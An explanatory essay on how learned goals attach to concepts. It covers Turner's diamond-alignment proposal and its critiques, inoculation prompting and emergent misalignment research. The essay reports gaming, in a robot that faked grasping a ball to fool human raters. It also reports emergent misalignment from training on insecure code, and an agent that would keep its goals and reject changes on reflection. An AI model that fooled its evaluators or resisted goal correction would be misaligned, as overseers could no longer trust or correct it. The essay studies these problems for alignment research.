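People can also give reasons for their choices, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), with a robot that learned from comparisons. If a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the preference could be for size or for colour. The method turns the person's stated reason into a direction in the network's representation and trains the network to predict the preference from that direction alone.

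Suppose the network represents a box by two numbers, one for size and one for redness, and the reason points along size. A large blue box is (1, 0) and a small red one is (0, 1). Adding the two numbers would give both boxes a reward of 1, but measuring along the direction of the reason gives the large box 1 and the small box 0. The network has to learn which direction stands for size, and if every large box in training is red, it could learn the direction for redness instead. The method still did well when the researchers swapped the colours. Its accuracy under such changes was up to 1.5 times that of the methods they compared it with, and robots trained with its rewards performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

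### Naming the feature to leave out

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Inoculation Prompting* by naming the unwanted feature. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

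In the odd-one-out rooms, naming texture made agents follow texture, whereas here naming Spanish stopped the model from adopting it. This is probably because the agents had to predict the sentence, while the language model received it as input. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish answers unsurprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less. This only works if the model already understands the instruction, and an untrained agent would not.

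In a related experiment on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced how much bad behaviour spread to other topics, but a similarly worded one that left out the errors did not. However, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that part of the effect may come from having any fixed text in training, because a model can learn to show a trait only when that text is present. The designer also needs to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, as Anthropic notes in its study of the technique.

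Even a clearly stated goal may not override what a model learned earlier. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was told its goal in words and had to reach it in a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent was still drawn to the useless key, with a measured bias of 75%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

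## A proposal to train an agent to want diamonds

Most of the agents discussed so far learned to see and to seek rewards at the same time. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) imagines an agent that knows a great deal about the world before it receives any reward. Turner argues that if the agent already has a concept of diamonds, rewards for approaching them would probably strengthen decisions based on that concept, and the agent would come to want diamonds rather than gems or shiny things in general.

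The essay is a thought experiment. Turner made up many of its details, expected a lot of them to be wrong, and offered it as a template that could be improved. Diamonds stand in for human values, which are much harder to specify. In the story the AI eventually kills everyone. Turner allows this because the only test is whether the AI goes on to make lots of diamonds, though not necessarily as many as possible.

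### Diamonds first, rewards later

The agent's network first learns to predict several kinds of data, with more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to imitate people carrying out tasks in a simulation, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them, and finally moves to a robot body. Turner expects the network to represent diamonds much as people do by this point. This expectation depends partly on the idea that different learners converge on the same concepts, and the evidence for that from image networks is mixed. But the training data would also help, since representing diamonds makes it easier to predict where a diamond-seeker will walk.

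The rewards begin only after this. People watch the robot between 50 and 1,000 times, rewarding it for approaching a diamond and penalising it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs, a small object that isn't a diamond, or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. The penalties matter to the argument because Turner accepts that rewarding only the approach to diamonds might teach the agent to approach gems, shiny objects or objects in general.

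Turner uses the term "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. The agent might have a strong shard for diamonds and a weak one for shiny things, and Turner's plan requires only that the diamond shard dominate. Later tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, get steadily harder, but each ends with a diamond and a reward.

### Why a reward might attach to a familiar concept

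A footnote to the essay appeals to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool that describes how training on one input changes a network's response to another. Suppose the network gives each object a score, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to approach it. After a small update from a reward for approaching object A, the score of object B changes roughly in proportion to

reward × (gradient of A's score · gradient of B's score)

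Each gradient lists how the score would respond to a small change in each weight. The dot product is large when the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way.

In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features the network already computes, and the gradient is the list of those features' activations. This example uses invented numbers and two features, "diamond" and "shiny". A cut diamond activates "diamond" at 2 and "shiny" at 1, a dull rough diamond activates only "diamond", at 2, and a piece of glass activates only "shiny", at 1. All scores start at zero. If training raises the cut diamond's score to 5, the rough diamond's score rises to 4 and the glass's to 1. The second row of the table swaps the strengths of the two features.

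| Features and training | Cut diamond | Rough diamond | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" stronger, rewards only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| "Shiny" stronger, rewards only | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| "Shiny" stronger, training also returns glass to 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The reward will therefore attach mainly to the concept of diamonds only if that concept is strongly active when the reward arrives. Turner passes on Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under the stone, which should activate the concept more strongly. The last row shows how much the counterexamples can help even when the visual cue starts out stronger. But they only work if the network already has a "diamond" feature, which an untrained network wouldn't have. Turner also suggests inspecting the network's active features and choosing training objects so that only the diamond feature separates rewarded approaches from penalised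 ones.

This would spare the designers from having to specify what purity or arrangement of atoms counts as a diamond, because the agent would be drawn most strongly to whatever most activated its diamond concept. Turner expects typical diamonds to activate it most.

As the agent learns more, it might form stranger concepts that predict rewards equally well. Turner expects gradient starvation to hold these concepts back, since an agent that already earns its rewards by seeking diamonds has little left to learn from those rewards. But if the agent began by seeking shininess, and no penalty corrected it, gradient starvation would hold back the diamond concept instead.

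One commenter doubted that this protection would last in very large networks. Their weights change less at each step, so early learning may have less effect on later learning. They may also generalise well because they strengthen every useful hypothesis at once. The commenter was unsure, partly because large networks also train on more data. Turner replied that effective learning algorithms may well have convenient properties, as human learning seems to. The two-stage maze agents kept some of their early preferences, but they were small and trained briefly, so they provide little evidence about very large networks.

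### When people reward a fake

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought most of the steps were right but saw a fatal flaw in the labels. Turner had originally written that the diamond concept would "perfectly classify" the situations in which the agent should and shouldn't approach. This assumes that people never reward the wrong object. If a convincing fake fools them, "looks like a diamond to the person watching" fits the rewards better than "diamond" does. The feedback then favours the wrong category, rather than leaving the category underspecified.

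Quintin Pope, who had given Turner feedback on the essay, doubted that a network would learn how people assign the rewards. Networks often memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning the more complicated process that explains them. People don't usually end up pursuing activity in their own reward circuits either, which they know about only from neuroscience.

Wentworth partly accepted this but replied that the agent only needs to learn a simple pattern in people's mistakes. For example, a simulated robot trained on human judgements learned to hold its grabber in front of a ball so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball.

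Turner withdrew the word "perfectly" and argued that occasional errors would do limited harm. If people rewarded 99% of approaches to cut stones but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, the agent might just favour cut stones somewhat. Wentworth answered that failing to reward a real diamond is harmless but rewarding a fake is dangerous. The agent may already have a category that includes both real diamonds and good imitations, since people use both in similar jewellery. Turner thought the agent would then value both, but that a category based on fooling people would remain weak because many other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would do little to strengthen it.

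Much of this dispute is about how a network's components gain influence. Wentworth expected a component's influence to grow exponentially with the amount of reward information it predicts correctly. Turner guessed that the effect of labelling errors would be closer to linear. Suppose the agent meets 1,000 objects, of which ten are fakes that people mistakenly reward. "Diamond" predicts 990 of the rewards and penalties correctly, and "looks like a diamond" predicts all 1,000. If influence is proportional to the number of correct predictions, the two have almost equal influence. If influence doubles with each correct prediction, "looks like a diamond" ends up 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as influential.

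Wentworth later said the argument didn't depend on exponential growth. Long training on varied data could have the same result, as could any competition in which the best-fitting component takes over. Pope instead expected a mixture of slightly different interpretations of "diamond", which would make the agent prefer polished stones to large slabs of pure diamond. Wentworth replied that a mixture gives little protection if all the interpretations in it contain the same errors.

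Some of the maze agents ended up with mixtures of preferences, as Pope's account would suggest. But their rewards contained no errors, so these results don't show whether a small number of rewarded fakes would gradually come to dominate an agent's preferences.

### Near diamonds or more diamonds

Even an agent with a perfect concept of diamonds has to learn what to do about them. Wentworth pointed out that "diamond" is only one part of "approach diamonds" or "produce diamonds", and that what matters is how briefly each goal can be described in the network's own terms. The table shows three goals that involve the same objects but favour different actions.

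| Action | Be near diamonds | Own diamonds | Have more diamonds exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand beside one in a museum | Yes | No | No |
| Buy one in a distant vault | No | Yes | No |
| Make one and leave it with someone else | No | No | Yes |

The proposal mostly rewards the agent for getting close to diamonds that already exist. Wentworth saw almost nothing in these rewards that would teach the agent to make more diamonds, and thought the agent might even come to dislike diamonds that were far away. Wentworth suggested rewarding the agent for causing diamonds to exist, or for the total amount of diamond in its environment.

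Turner replied that the agent would already have learned from imitating people how to approach things, so the reward would only have to connect that skill to the diamond concept. Making diamonds would be a larger step. Turner agreed that designers could add it to the training tasks, but expected an agent that wanted to acquire diamonds to want to make them anyway. Turner mentioned liking the idea of Dyson swarms, vast collections of satellites that would gather a star's energy, without ever having been rewarded for building one. This shows that a person can want things very different from what they were rewarded for, but it gives no particular reason to expect an agent that wants to approach diamonds to want to make them too.

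### Would the preference survive?

In October 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, replied that a preference for diamonds would probably not survive as the agent became more capable. He argued that rewarding the agent for walking up to diamonds would not make it intelligent, and that training it on tasks that require thinking would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent could come to value these for their own sake. He also expected it to develop several goals related to diamonds, including glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, and being near diamonds.

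An agent able to examine its own goals would then have to settle the conflicts between them. Soares compared this to a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels a quiet unease about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the person may side with the unease after thinking it over. Similarly, the strongest goal during training might not be the one that remains after the agent reflects.

Turner answered that the later tasks do require thinking, and that it would be fine for the agent to value other things as well as diamonds. Turner agreed that related goals were a serious worry, but asked why they would replace the diamond goal instead of existing alongside it. On the question of reflection, Turner relied on the essay's argument that an agent that mostly chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to will reject a plan to stop caring about diamonds, because that plan leads to fewer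 of them.

This argument works only if the agent already cares mainly about diamonds and can foresee how its goals will change. Turner conceded that reflection could be sensitive to details and needed more serious study. In a comment on the original essay, Turner admitted that even a smart agent might give in to temptation, like a person who opens a web page after predicting that it will be bad for them.

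The concept itself could also change. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this is unlikely for everyday kinds such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs reliably than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien. The ancient Greeks had much the same concept of a dog as we do, but modern physics would be alien to them.

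"Diamond" belongs partly to both groups. People recognise a gemstone by its appearance, but chemists define diamond by its crystal structure, and their definition also covers black stones and industrial grit. An agent that learned chemistry might extend its preference to the grit or keep it for gemstones. "Near" could cause more trouble. Turner asks what would happen if an agent that thought of itself as a robot discovered that it was running on computers spread across a server farm. It is unclear what would then count as being near a diamond.

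### What each side should expect

Researchers could test the two sides' claims in an experiment with carrots. They would take a pretrained image network, check that it represents purple carrots as carrots, and use it as an agent's encoder. They would then reward the agent for reaching ordinary carrots in rooms where nothing else is orange. In the test, the agent would choose between a purple carrot, which fits the familiar concept, and an orange traffic cone, which fits the simpler cue of color. Agents with untrained encoders would be the comparison group. Neither side stated predictions for this experiment, so those in the table are inferred from their arguments.

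| Training | Expected from Turner's argument | Expected from the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for carrots only | Pretrained agents choose the purple carrot more often than untrained ones do, though some may choose the cone | Agents pick up several related goals, and many choose the cone |
| Also penalties for cones | A few penalties are enough to make the carrot concept dominate | Agents avoid cones but still seek other things that resemble carrots |
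| Also mistaken rewards for some plastic carrots | Agents gain a mild interest in plastic carrots | "Looks like a carrot" gains influence as training continues and eventually wins |
| Harder tasks that end at a carrot | The preference for carrots lasts as long as it keeps earning rewards | Goals learned from the tasks compete with it and may displace it |

The first two rows reflect Soares's worry about related goals, the third reflects Wentworth's worry about labels, and the fourth reflects Soares's worry about growing capability. In the third row, the people giving the rewards would have to mistake the plastic carrots for real ones, but the network would have to distinguish the two for the agent to treat them differently.

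If pretrained agents chose the cone as often as untrained ones and needed just as many penalties to stop, it would be strong evidence against Turner's claim. A strong preference for the purple carrot would support the claim only for the early part of the story, since the experiment would not test whether the preference survived reflection.

Turner thinks such early tests would be informative because the diamond preference is supposed to form long before the agent becomes very capable. The essay cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that networks with different designs learn the examples in a dataset in a similar order. That gives some reason to expect small networks to resemble larger networks that are early in their training, but a shared order of learning doesn't show which category a reward will pick out.

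The experiments described so far leave this question open. The networks that strongly favoured colour in the tests by Scimeca and colleagues had no earlier training. Demircan and colleagues gave simple learners pretrained representations. These learners did learn about animals and food from feedback, but no simpler cue, such as colour, consistently predicted the same rewards.

Language models offer indirect evidence that training can draw on a broad concept a network already has. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, January 2026), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues could confine misbehaviour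 to one area only by penalising changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, training favoured the broad solution, which fit the examples more efficiently and held up better when the researchers disturbed the weights. These models learned by imitating examples, with no reward, and the results concern conduct, not categories of object. If rewards work in a similar way, a diamond agent might most easily use a broader existing concept, such as "treasure", and the penalties for approaching sapphires would be needed to rule it out.
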